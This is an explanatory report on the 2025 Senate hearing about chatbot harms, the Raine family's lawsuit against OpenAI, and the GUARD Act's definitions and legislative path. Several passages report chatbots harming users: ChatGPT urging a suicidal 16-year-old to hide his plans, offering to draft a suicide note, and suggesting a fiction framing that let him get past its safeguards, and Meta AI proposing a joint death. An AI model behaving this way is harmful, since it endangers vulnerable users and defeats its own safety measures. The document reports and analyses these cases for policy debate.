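# The September 2025 Senate hearing on chatbot harms and what the GUARD Act would mean for ChatGPT

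## The September 2025 hearing and what it heard about ChatGPT

On 16 September 2025, a US Senate subcommittee took sworn testimony about AI chatbots, programs that converse by generating replies to what users type or say. Three parents described what had happened to their sons. One of them, Matthew Raine, spoke about ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. It is a general-purpose chatbot that most people use for practical advice or writing, though some, including teenagers, also turn to it for emotional support.

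Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, and Richard Durbin of Illinois is its senior Democrat. The subcommittee can call witnesses, put them under oath and gather material for legislation, but it cannot fine a company, order a product off the market or rule on who caused a death. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the September hearing the first major one by US lawmakers on chatbot safety and linked it to a series of press reports about troubling exchanges, some of which had led to self-harm. The Raine family had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier. Six weeks after the hearing, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep anyone under 18 from using AI companions.

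Only Raine's case centred on ChatGPT. Megan Garcia of Florida testified about Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. A mother from Texas, listed as Jane Doe, described her son's paranoia and self-harm after he began using the same service. Both women have sued its maker. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that tests technology for families, spoke mostly about Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association spoke about chatbots in general, including those in toys, and singled out Character.AI for a bot that had posed as a licensed psychologist.

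No witness represented a company. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Hawley says he invited company representatives, but he names only Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and later refers to "Meta and other corporate executives". Those invited declined, according to Lima-Strong. No senator said OpenAI was among them, so it is unclear whether the company declined an invitation or never received one.

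### Matthew Raine's account

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began confiding suicidal thoughts to it that November. His parents thought it was a study tool. His father told the senators that he and his wife had no idea Adam was struggling, and that he realized only in hindsight that Adam had been avoiding him for the last 30 to 45 days. About a week after the death, they got into Adam's phone expecting to find evidence of bullying or a dare gone wrong, and found his conversations with ChatGPT instead.

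Raine (2025), in *Written Testimony*, described ChatGPT as a homework helper that became a confidant and then a "suicide coach". When Adam shared ordinary teenage anxieties, ChatGPT's replies drew out more of them. After some months, he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, whereas it had seen "the darkest thoughts, the fear, the tenderness". Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him. ChatGPT told him to keep it hidden: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to draft a suicide note. On Adam's last night, by Raine's account, ChatGPT helped with the preparations.

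Raine also said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam, which puts Adam's mentions at a little over 200. This count does not separate replies that encouraged Adam from replies that gave a hotline number. Chatbot replies also tend to be longer than the messages that prompt them, so some imbalance is to be expected even from a chatbot that responds appropriately. For both reasons, the quoted replies are much better evidence than the ratio.

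Raine relied on others for his claims about OpenAI's conduct. He cited public reporting for the claim that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat Google to market. In his written answers to Senators Cory Booker and Adam Schiff after the hearing (*Questions for the Record*), he said that he and his wife "believe" OpenAI's own systems were flagging Adam's chats for self-harm. He may well be right, but he is not in a position to know, and the lawsuit is the place to find out.

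The written answers are more useful on how the safeguards failed. Schiff asked why referrals to crisis lines had not been enough. Raine replied that ChatGPT often discussed suicide at length without giving a hotline number, pointing Adam to professional help or ending the chat. When it did give a warning, the conversation continued. In one exchange ChatGPT held back and then asked whether Adam was "asking from a writing or world-building angle". Adam said he was building a character, and ChatGPT gave him the information. Raine said the warnings eventually stopped. He added that Adam used ChatGPT more often and for longer during the final months, and that it remembered personal details and mirrored the way Adam wrote. From this he inferred that the product was built to keep his son talking. The logs do show this pattern, but Adam's chats alone can't establish whether OpenAI intended it.

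Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o. He was unimpressed that the company had asked for 120 days to report back on improvements. In the written answers, he asked Congress to mandate safety testing, impose real penalties and call OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify. He also wanted ChatGPT not to discuss self-harm with minors at all.

Senator Katie Britt asked each witness for the one change that would matter most. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said he wouldn't want a 20-year-old spoken to in that way either. He thought the problem was systemic and fixable, and pointed out that ChatGPT would already shut down some politically sensitive topics. Later, under questioning from Senator Amy Klobuchar, he also wondered why young people should use AI for companionship at all. But his main complaint was about how the product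 behaves. His remark about the 20-year-old fits poorly with the bill that followed, since a rule about who may use ChatGPT wouldn't change how it speaks to adults.

### The surveys and tests

Torney's best-known figure was that three in four teenagers use AI companions. It came from nationally representative polling by Common Sense Media, though he didn't give the senators the sample size or the wording of the question. In his opening statement he said teenagers "are already using" companions, but when Durbin asked for the number again, he said they "have used" them, which would include anyone who had tried one once. His second figure, that 37% of parents know their children are using AI, covers AI of every kind. Neither figure is specific to ChatGPT, and the GUARD Act has its own definition of "AI companion".

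Common Sense Media ran its tests with Stanford Medicine. On Meta AI, the testers used accounts set up as belonging to 14-year-olds, described severe eating disorders and said that they wanted to kill themselves. Torney said that even when a prompt contained an obvious reference to suicide, only about one conversation in five brought up appropriate help. In one chat, Meta AI proposed that it and the teenager die together, and it raised suicide plans again in later conversations without prompting. Torney said that journalists at *The Washington Post* had independently verified these unprompted returns to suicide plans and numerous other findings. The individual failures are serious whatever the overall rate, but "one in five" is hard to rely on because Torney didn't say how many conversations it was based on.

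None of these results was for ChatGPT, and the hearing gave no figure for how often ChatGPT failed in controlled testing. Torney said that unnamed "AI models" had responded to descriptions of psychotic symptoms with praise. He also argued that no chatbot could reliably discuss mental health, because all of them are trained on internet text that includes suicide forums. When Hawley asked which companies were worst, Torney named Meta and Character.AI.

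Prinstein argued from developmental psychology that puberty makes adolescents unusually sensitive to social feedback before they can stop themselves from staying online too long, and that a chatbot that agrees with almost everything exploits this. He said it also takes up time they would otherwise spend learning to handle disagreement with other people. He claimed that almost half of young children interact with AI daily and that many young people trust AI more than their parents or teachers, but in his spoken testimony he named no study for either claim. When Britt asked about long-term effects, he answered that far more research was needed, "because of course, AI just started". That answer deserved more attention than it got, because the mechanism he described is plausible but the evidence on what chatbots do to adolescents over several years did not yet exist.

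The other witnesses' remedies were closer than Raine's to what Hawley and Blumenthal would soon propose. Torney wanted "robust age assurance", meaning reliable ways to tell a user's age, and no AI companions for minors. He also asked for liability when AI systems harm children, mandatory safety testing with public reporting of failures, and protection for states' right to make their own rules. Garcia asked for age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Prinstein's recommendations included frequent reminders that the user is talking to a machine, a ban on chatbots presenting themselves as therapists, and a ban on selling children's data.

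### How much weight the record can bear

The hearing produced strong evidence on one point, that in at least one case ChatGPT spent months giving a suicidal 16-year-old replies that no competent adult would have given him. Raine testified under oath and quoted the logs. According to reports, OpenAI later based its defence on context and responsibility rather than on a claim that the quotations were invented.

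The evidence is much weaker on two further points. The first is whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Raine told Hawley that if ChatGPT had answered differently about the sign Adam wanted to leave, "I believe Adam would be here today." That may be true, but a chat log can't show what would have happened otherwise. No witness had independently examined Adam's history, and nobody was there to cross-examine.

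The hearing also could not show how common these harms are. It heard from only three families, and Hawley chose witnesses with terrible stories, as chairs of such hearings usually do. The closest thing to a measurement came six weeks later, in October 2025, when OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI estimated that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

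That figure shows that suicidal users are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users but still a very large number of people, so even a low rate of bad replies would reach many of them. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT replies badly, how many of these users are minors, how many died, or whether talking to ChatGPT made them safer or less safe. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, so detecting an effect would require comparing these users with similar people who don't use one. The weekly totals can't be added together, because the same person may be counted in more than one week. The figure is also OpenAI's own estimate of something rare and hard to detect, and it could easily miss users who hide their intent, for instance by claiming to be writing fiction.

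Raine cited a much smaller number from an interview the week before the hearing, in which Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week could be talking to ChatGPT about suicide and then killing themselves. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's estimate, which covers everyone who shows signs of planning or intent, not only those who die. Neither estimate measures how many of those deaths a better reply would have prevented.

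### OpenAI's reply and the lawsuit

OpenAI responded on the morning of the hearing with a post by Altman on teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy. He wrote that the company was building a system to estimate users' ages, and that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even in a creative-writing setting. Raine later described the creative-writing loophole in his written answers. Hawley held up the post and summarised it, with some sarcasm, as a promise that ChatGPT would "amend its ways". He then read out the reply in which ChatGPT had urged Adam to keep his plans hidden, and concluded that these companies could not be trusted. Apart from Hawley, only Klobuchar questioned Raine about what ChatGPT had done. She noted that it had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times but kept encouraging him when he ignored the referrals. The senators directed most of their anger at Meta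 and Character.AI.

Matthew and Maria Raine had filed their suit in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. It was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). But Garcia's similar case against Character.AI was already under way, and the judge had let most of her claims proceed. The Raines allege negligence, product liability and wrongful death. Their lawyer Jay Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The family expects to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). OpenAI at first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing.

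In its November 2025 defence, OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, had obtained information about suicide from another AI platform and a website devoted to the subject, and had told ChatGPT that people in his life ignored his cries for help. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, that he had got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, and that using the product for suicide or self-harm broke its terms of service. In the filing, OpenAI attributed the harm to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" and similar causes, according to NBC's reporting, which is quoted in LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*.

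Much of this is compatible with what Raine told the Senate. The chats could contain both a hundred referrals and 1,275 mentions of suicide, and both sides agree that Adam said he was building a character. OpenAI treats that as a user evading a safeguard, while Raine says ChatGPT suggested the evasion to a child and then accepted it. If his quotation is accurate and complete, he has the stronger case on this point, because a safeguard offers little protection when ChatGPT tells the user how to get around it. The argument from Adam's earlier history is harder for the family to answer because it bears directly on what caused his death, the question on which the hearing had least to offer.

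In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined the case with 11 other California suits over ChatGPT in JCCP 5431, a coordinated proceeding for managing similar cases from different counties together. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the coordination and Raine opposed it. The order also stayed all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned. By August that judge was Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

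The Raines' suit is still pending in December 2026, and the proceeding that includes it is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join that proceeding. On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts, as Florida had done in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, a charge that depends much less on proving what caused any one death.

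## What the GUARD Act requires and where it stands in Congress

The GUARD Act (the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, S. 3062) is still a bill. It would let the federal government act against a chatbot company without proving what caused anyone's death. Hawley filed the original version, the introduced text, on 28 October 2025. On 30 April 2026 the Judiciary Committee approved a complete rewrite, the reported text, which went to the full Senate on 11 May. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), the official print, contains both, with the introduced text struck through and the reported text in italics. The reported text is now the relevant version, and it would impose far fewer duties on a general-purpose chatbot than the introduced text.

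### Two layers of duties

Under the reported text, some duties apply to every AI chatbot and others only to AI companions. An AI chatbot is software that takes open-ended input and gives responses that are not fully predetermined. The definition excludes tools that give only limited replies and can't go beyond one narrow purpose, which probably describes an airline's booking assistant. ChatGPT will discuss almost anything, so it is an AI chatbot, and OpenAI is a "covered entity" because it offers ChatGPT to the public.

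Every AI chatbot would have to tell users, including adults, at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system and not a human being. It could not claim to be human when asked, or present itself as a licensed therapist, doctor, lawyer or other professional. At the start of each conversation and "at reasonably regular intervals", it would also have to tell all users that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional.

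Two criminal offences would also apply to every AI chatbot. The first is offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or gives them certain erotic material. The second is offering one that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to kill or injure themselves, commit homicide or carry out imminent unlawful violence. For either offence, prosecutors would have to show that the company knew what the chatbot was doing or went ahead despite being aware of a serious risk (reckless disregard). Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000 but no prison term.

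The remaining duties apply only to AI companions, roughly defined as chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. A company offering one would have to require an account, verify that each user is an adult, repeat the check periodically and turn minors away. On the day the law took effect, the company would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user passed the check. It could collect only the data it needed to verify age, and could not sell or share that data. The ban on minors has no exception for parental consent, even for 17-year-olds.

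Nearly all the expensive requirements in the reported text would apply to OpenAI only if ChatGPT is an AI companion. If it isn't, the bill would not require OpenAI to check users' ages. OpenAI might still want to, because both offences concern minors, and it would be hard to treat minors differently without knowing which users are minors.

### How the two texts differ

| Point | Introduced text (October 2025) | Reported text (May 2026) |
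|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age verification | All AI chatbots | AI companions only |
| Reminder that the user is talking to an AI | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation only |
| Maximum criminal fine and civil penalty | $100,000 per offence or violation | $250,000 per offence or violation |
| Suicide and violence offence | Chatbot "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age | Chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to do these things or commit homicide |
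| Sexual content offence | Chatbot "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexual conduct | Chatbot actually engages minors in it or gives them erotic material |
| Who can commit the offences | Anyone who designs, develops or makes available the chatbot | Anyone who makes it publicly available |
| US Attorney General | Subpoena power and authority to make any rules needed to carry out the Act | No subpoena power in the Act and no rules that go beyond it |

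The first row makes the biggest difference to OpenAI. The introduced text would have required the company to freeze its American users' ChatGPT accounts on a single day and restore each one only after an age check. Nobody in the United States could have used ChatGPT without an account. The reported text would impose these requirements only if ChatGPT counted as an AI companion.

The reported text raises the fine but narrows the suicide offence. The introduced text would have covered Matthew Raine's hypothetical 20-year-old, but the reported text does not. The new verbs also make the offence harder to prove, even when the victim is a minor. A prosecutor could more easily argue that ChatGPT encouraged suicide when it offered to draft Adam's note than that it solicited or induced it.

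The change in who can commit the offences matters because OpenAI also sells other companies access to its models, which they use to build their own products. Under the reported text, the company that offers a chatbot to the public seems to be responsible for it. OpenAI would therefore be responsible for ChatGPT, but probably not for a companion app that another company built on its models.

Many published accounts describe the wrong version of the bill. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* covered the committee vote but gave the maximum fine as $100,000. K-12 Dive repeated that figure and wrote that all chatbot users would have to verify their age, as did Medill News Service. Both statements are true of the introduced text but not of the version the committee approved. The Record also wrote that users would have to prove their age every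 time they talked to an AI companion, but both versions call only for periodic checks and don't say how often.

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill after the vote that everyone using a chatbot would have to pass an age check, which could threaten anonymous speech. Her concern about anonymity is reasonable, but the reported text would require age checks only for users of AI companions.

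The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published its objections to the bill as introduced three days before the vote. It argued that "companies won't parse small distinctions" and would shut minors out. This objection still applies to the rewritten bill more than most do. Companies could now avoid age checks more easily, by making sure their chatbots are not companions, but the larger penalty and the uncertainty about what counts as a companion both give them reason to be overcautious.

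Even the sponsor's summaries are unreliable on the bill's scope. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, listed new crimes for companies that knowingly offer minors AI companions that solicit or produce sexual content. The offences in the introduced text covered all AI chatbots, included reckless disregard as well as knowing conduct, and extended to suicide.

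### Enforcement and state law

Under the reported text, the US Attorney General could sue in federal court over missing notices, missing age checks or a failure to keep minors off AI companions. The court could order the company to comply, award restitution and impose civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation. The bill does not define what counts as a single violation. If each conversation without the required notice counted as one, 1,000 such conversations would expose a company to as much as $250 million in penalties. A court might well count differently, but for a product with hundreds of millions of users, the total would depend far more on how violations are counted than on the maximum for each one.

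The introduced text would have let the Attorney General demand documents and testimony, but the reported text omits that power. Investigators would have to rely on whatever other laws allow until they filed suit and could use ordinary court procedures. The Attorney General could still make regulations under the reported text, but those regulations could not add requirements that the Act doesn't expressly authorize or regulate AI development in general.

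State attorneys general could also sue in federal or state court to enforce the same duties, but they could seek only an injunction (a court order to stop or change a practice), not the $250,000 penalties. Neither text gives families a right to sue under it. Parents in the Raines' position would still need a claim under other law, such as negligence or product liability, though a breach of the Act might serve as evidence.

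Both texts leave in force any state law that is "at least as protective of users" as the Act, much as Torney had asked. A state measure like New York's S 9051, which concerns chatbots and minors, would apply to OpenAI alongside the GUARD Act if it met that standard. But a state law could be stricter than the Act on what a chatbot may do with a teenager and looser on age checks. The clause includes no method for comparing the two, so a court would have to decide whether to compare them as a whole or provision by provision. The clause also does not expressly cancel weaker state laws, so their status is unclear.

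The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment. If it became law on 31 December 2026, OpenAI would have until 29 June 2027 to comply. The reported text adds a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the Act in force if a court found one part unconstitutional. This could be important because the ban on minors and the age checks are more obvious targets for a free-speech challenge than the notice that a chatbot is not human.

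### From introduction to the committee vote

Hawley introduced the bill with Blumenthal, Republican Katie Britt and Democrats Mark Warner and Chris Murphy. Seven more senators had joined by 10 December 2025, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Hawley's office. When the bill left committee, it had 20 sponsors: 13 Democrats and seven Republicans.

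The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) records a vote of 22 to 0 on 30 April, with six senators voting by proxy. The committee first adopted Hawley's rewrite by unanimous consent. The rewrite, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), is nearly identical to the reported text and easier to read than the official print.

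Although the vote was unanimous, at least two senators still wanted changes to the bill. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for it but said he had "questions and concerns" about privacy and security in the age checks and wanted to keep working on that section, Roll Call reported. Immediately after the vote, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called for changes to what Medill described as a total ban on children's access to chatbots. He cited a Texas school that he said had achieved extraordinary results using AI with children. Neither text contains a total ban, but his objection would be stronger if the definition of an AI companion turned out to cover general-purpose chatbots that pupils use for schoolwork.

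Hawley called the bill "very modest" and said he had at times wanted to go much further, according to Duball in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Blumenthal warned colleagues to expect "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" and free-speech arguments under the First Amendment. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told Medill the government had a strong chance of defeating such a challenge. He thought chatbot companies had a weaker claim to free-speech protection than social media companies. The courts may disagree, particularly about the age checks, which would also affect adults.

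On the day of the committee vote, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8623. A companion bill lets the House begin work without waiting for the Senate, but both chambers must still pass the same wording. Foushee had in mind two earlier Senate-approved bills on children's online safety and privacy, which Duball noted had stalled in the House after amendments there endangered their bipartisan support.

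### Rival bills and the time left

On 29 June 2026 the House passed a different plan, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. The package combines a revised version of the Kids Online Safety Act with other internet bills, studies and reporting requirements, according to McKinney (2026) in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*. She writes for the EFF, which opposes the package as an attempt to control web browsing and private messaging. Many senators instead object because the House removed a provision they regard as essential, a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) also identifies the competing Senate legislation as an obstacle.

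That competition grew on 5 August, when the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, this set up a clash with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless".

The GUARD Act's most important Senate rival, as far as ChatGPT is concerned, is probably the CHATBOT Act, S. 4407, by Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. It also has unanimous committee approval, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The bill relies on parents rather than on a ban like the GUARD Act's. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to provide family accounts for children under 13 that let parents control privacy settings and time spent, and see a log of conversations. The log would address one problem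 the hearing exposed, since Adam Raine's parents saw his chats only after his death. But family accounts would be optional for teenagers such as Adam, who was 16.

Two later proposals focus more on what companies build. The SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855, would create a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control in chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Republican John Curtis of Utah introduced it in June with Adam Schiff, who had voted for the GUARD Act in committee. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots for* (2026) reports that in July, Democrat Andy Kim and Republican Jon Husted proposed requiring parental safeguards and barring chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. The Kim–Husted bill's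 self-harm provision addresses Raine's main complaint more closely than the GUARD Act's ban does.

The Senate had apparently not voted on the GUARD Act by mid-November 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no AI bill with enough support to move. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a solution to be ready for a vote. This is only indirect evidence about a child-safety bill, because the comments in the article mostly concerned the dangers of the most advanced AI models, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill it mentions is a separate proposal for government testing. A firmer obstacle is that this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Hawley and Blumenthal would then have to reintroduce the GUARD Act under a new number and take it back through committee.

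## Whether ChatGPT counts as an AI companion, and what follows for teenagers

How the GUARD Act would affect teenagers who use ChatGPT depends mostly on how it defines an AI companion, whether Congress passes the bill in its last weeks or the sponsors start again in 2027. Neither text names any product. Under the reported text, ChatGPT probably acts as a companion in some teenagers' conversations and not in others, and the bill has no rule for a product that is a companion only some of the time.

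### What each text counts as a companion

ChatGPT would probably have counted as an AI companion under the GUARD Act as introduced. The bill's definition covered chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses", as ChatGPT plainly does, and that are "designed to encourage or facilitate" the simulation of friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication, or interpersonal or emotional interaction. OpenAI could have argued that it designed a general assistant and that users bring the emotions themselves, but "facilitate" is a broad term, and almost any friendly exchange is an interpersonal interaction. The Attorney General could also have pointed to traits Matthew Raine described, such as ChatGPT's memory for personal details and the way it mirrored his son's writing.

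The reported text, as the U.S. Senate printed it, drops the word "designed" and turns on how the chatbot behaves. The chatbot must act in a way that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user". It must also do at least one of the following:

- show "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment" toward the user;
- engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user";
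- present a persistent identity, persona or character and hold itself out as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity".

The bill defines none of these phrases. It also isn't certain that "sustained" applies to "emotional interaction" as well as to "relationship". The grammar suggests that it does, but if it doesn't, a single emotional conversation could be enough to meet the definition.

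The condition about emotional disclosures is the strangest because it depends largely on what the user writes. A chatbot that never expresses affection and always urges a teenager to talk to a parent could still meet it. "Social entity" is also vague, and could mean anything from a pretend friend to any program that converses. A court would probably read the term alongside "sentient being" and "fictional character", as something that poses as a person or character. ChatGPT in its ordinary voice presents itself as an AI system, so it would then fall outside the "social entity" condition.

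### Three invented 16-year-olds

Suppose Anna uses ChatGPT only for algebra. Under the reported text, her conversations do not come near the definition of an AI companion. ChatGPT may praise her questions, but that is not affection, and she shares little about her feelings. Under the introduced text, ChatGPT could still meet the definition, because the test was what OpenAI had designed it to do, regardless of how Anna used it.

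Ben's grandmother has died. He writes to ChatGPT about her most nights for several weeks, with memory switched on so it can draw on earlier conversations. He is clearly making emotional disclosures, and ChatGPT is engaging with them. If it recalls his grandmother's name, asks how the funeral went and says it is sorry, OpenAI would struggle to deny that it also simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. Under the bill as introduced, the Attorney General could have called the same exchanges "therapeutic communication", though OpenAI could still have disputed whether ChatGPT was designed for that.

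Ben's case resembles the early part of Adam Raine's. In his written answers, Adam's father quoted ChatGPT telling Adam that it was "still here" and still his friend, which would also count as attachment. But Ben's conversations might be harmless, or even good for him. The definition doesn't distinguish between a reply that isolates a grieving boy and one that sends him to talk to his mother.

If Carla has ChatGPT play a character she invented, whether it counts as an AI companion depends on the character. The reported text covers a devoted boyfriend who picks up each night where they left off about as clearly as it covers anything. A ship's captain in an adventure story is also a fictional character with a persistent persona, but he may have no relationship with Carla herself. A few weeks of affectionate banter could make him a companion, and the bill doesn't specify when that happens. The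 introduced text would have raised a different difficulty, because OpenAI could have argued that Carla designed the boyfriend.

### All of ChatGPT or one feature

Anna could lose her algebra help because of Ben's and Carla's conversations. Both texts define a companion as a kind of AI chatbot, and an AI chatbot as an "interactive computer service or software application". ChatGPT is one application, and each user generally has one account for everything in it. If the whole application counts as a companion because of how it talks to Ben, OpenAI would have to freeze Anna's account too, along with those of millions of adults.

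The Judiciary Committee's rewrite of the bill supports a decent argument against that result. It confined the account and age-check duties to companions and replaced "chatbots" with "companions" throughout the findings. The change would have achieved much less if every general-purpose chatbot were a companion. A court might therefore apply the test only to a feature, such as role-play with saved characters, and not to the rest of ChatGPT. But the definition doesn't mention features or modes, and it is hard to see how a company would freeze part of an account.

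The Attorney General could perhaps settle by regulation whether ChatGPT counts as an AI companion, though the reported text does not let regulations add new requirements. A rule that let companies isolate their companion features would probably be allowed, because it would reduce the burden on them. A rule that declared all of ChatGPT a companion would be easier to challenge.

If ChatGPT as a whole is a companion, OpenAI must block everyone under 18 in the United States from using it. Neither version of the bill provides a way for Anna's parents to consent on her behalf or for her school to get her an exemption. EFF objected that the original bill gave users no way to appeal a mistaken age check, and the rewrite didn't add one.

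If ChatGPT isn't a companion, all three teenagers can keep using it, and OpenAI has only the duties it has to every user: giving the notices, keeping ChatGPT from posing as a human or a professional, and complying with the two criminal provisions. Ben could go on writing to it every night. ChatGPT would remind him that it is not human and doesn't provide psychological services, but the bill would not require parental controls, time limits or any particular care in how it answers him. This is the bill's biggest weakness for a product like ChatGPT, because it either excludes teenagers or leaves them with close to ordinary access, and most of the difficult cases fall between the two.

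### Designing around the definition

OpenAI would have good reason to keep ChatGPT outside the definition, at least for users it believes are minors. It could turn off ChatGPT's memory for them, refuse to play characters and make the replies less warm. Character.AI has already gone further. From 25 November 2025, it barred minors from open-ended chats and let them only generate content with its characters, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI*.

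Emotional disclosures are harder to prevent through design, because OpenAI controls ChatGPT's replies but not what teenagers type. A cautious design would stop the conversation as soon as Ben mentioned his grandmother, offer a helpline number and return to schoolwork. A brief referral hardly simulates a relationship, so the definition allows it.

For Adam, that would have been far better than the replies he received, and his father wants ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm with minors at all. Ben is grieving, not suicidal, but a company worried about penalties has a reason to turn him away too. If he has told nobody else, he may take the refusal as a sign that he shouldn't have spoken, or find another chatbot with weaker safeguards. Nobody could estimate from the hearing how often this would happen. Witnesses described terrible replies, but none compared them with refusals or with sympathetic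 replies that pointed a teenager toward help.

### The case against a ban

EFF raised the algebra problem shortly before the committee vote. It also said a teenager returning a product might lose access to a customer-service chatbot because the chatbot had apologized. This example was far-fetched but not unreasonable as a criticism of the introduced text, which EFF was quoting. It is weak against the reported text, because apologizing for a faulty product doesn't simulate a sustained relationship. A bot that can discuss only orders and returns also may not be an "AI chatbot" under either text.

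EFF's argument is stronger for general-purpose products. Its earlier piece argued that the definition in the bill as introduced would "easily sweep in" ChatGPT, and noted that courts were already hearing claims that conversational AI manipulates users' emotions to keep them engaged. The rewritten definition is less likely to include ChatGPT but still could, and Ben's case shows why.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, criticised the amended bill in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, emphasising what minors would lose. It argues that companions can serve as tutors, coaches or therapists and let young people practise social skills under less pressure than in real life. ITIF also says that most young people use companions as a tool and don't mistake them for friends, but it gives no figures. Even if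 that is true, the argument for the bill concerns the minority who do mistake them for friends.

ITIF's complaint about parents is stronger. A single rule for everyone under 18 treats a 13-year-old like a 17-year-old and gives parents no say, even when they know exactly what their child is using. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) sets out the think tank's alternative, in which parents could mark a device as a child's and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that signal. It also recommends better parental controls, clear definitions with exemptions, and specific measures for conversations about suicide. The device signal would be much less intrusive than universal age checks, but it would protect only children whose parents had switched it on.

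### The case for one

Hawley maintains that the bill doesn't ban children from chatbots, according to ITIF. This is true of chatbots that aren't companions, which minors could still use under both texts. Under the reported text, homework help alone wouldn't make a chatbot a companion. But the bill protects schoolwork only indirectly, so if a court decided that ChatGPT as a whole was a companion, Hawley's assurance wouldn't help Anna.

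The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that severe harm often stems from an intense emotional bond with a chatbot. On this view, it makes sense to prohibit the relationship instead of waiting for a harmful message. Adam had been confiding in ChatGPT for months by the time it told him to keep his plans hidden. A filter that caught only the worst replies would have left his dependence in place. The group has called on OpenAI to keep children out of open-ended chats "until they can do so safely". The bill goes further, since its ban would continue even if the product became safe.

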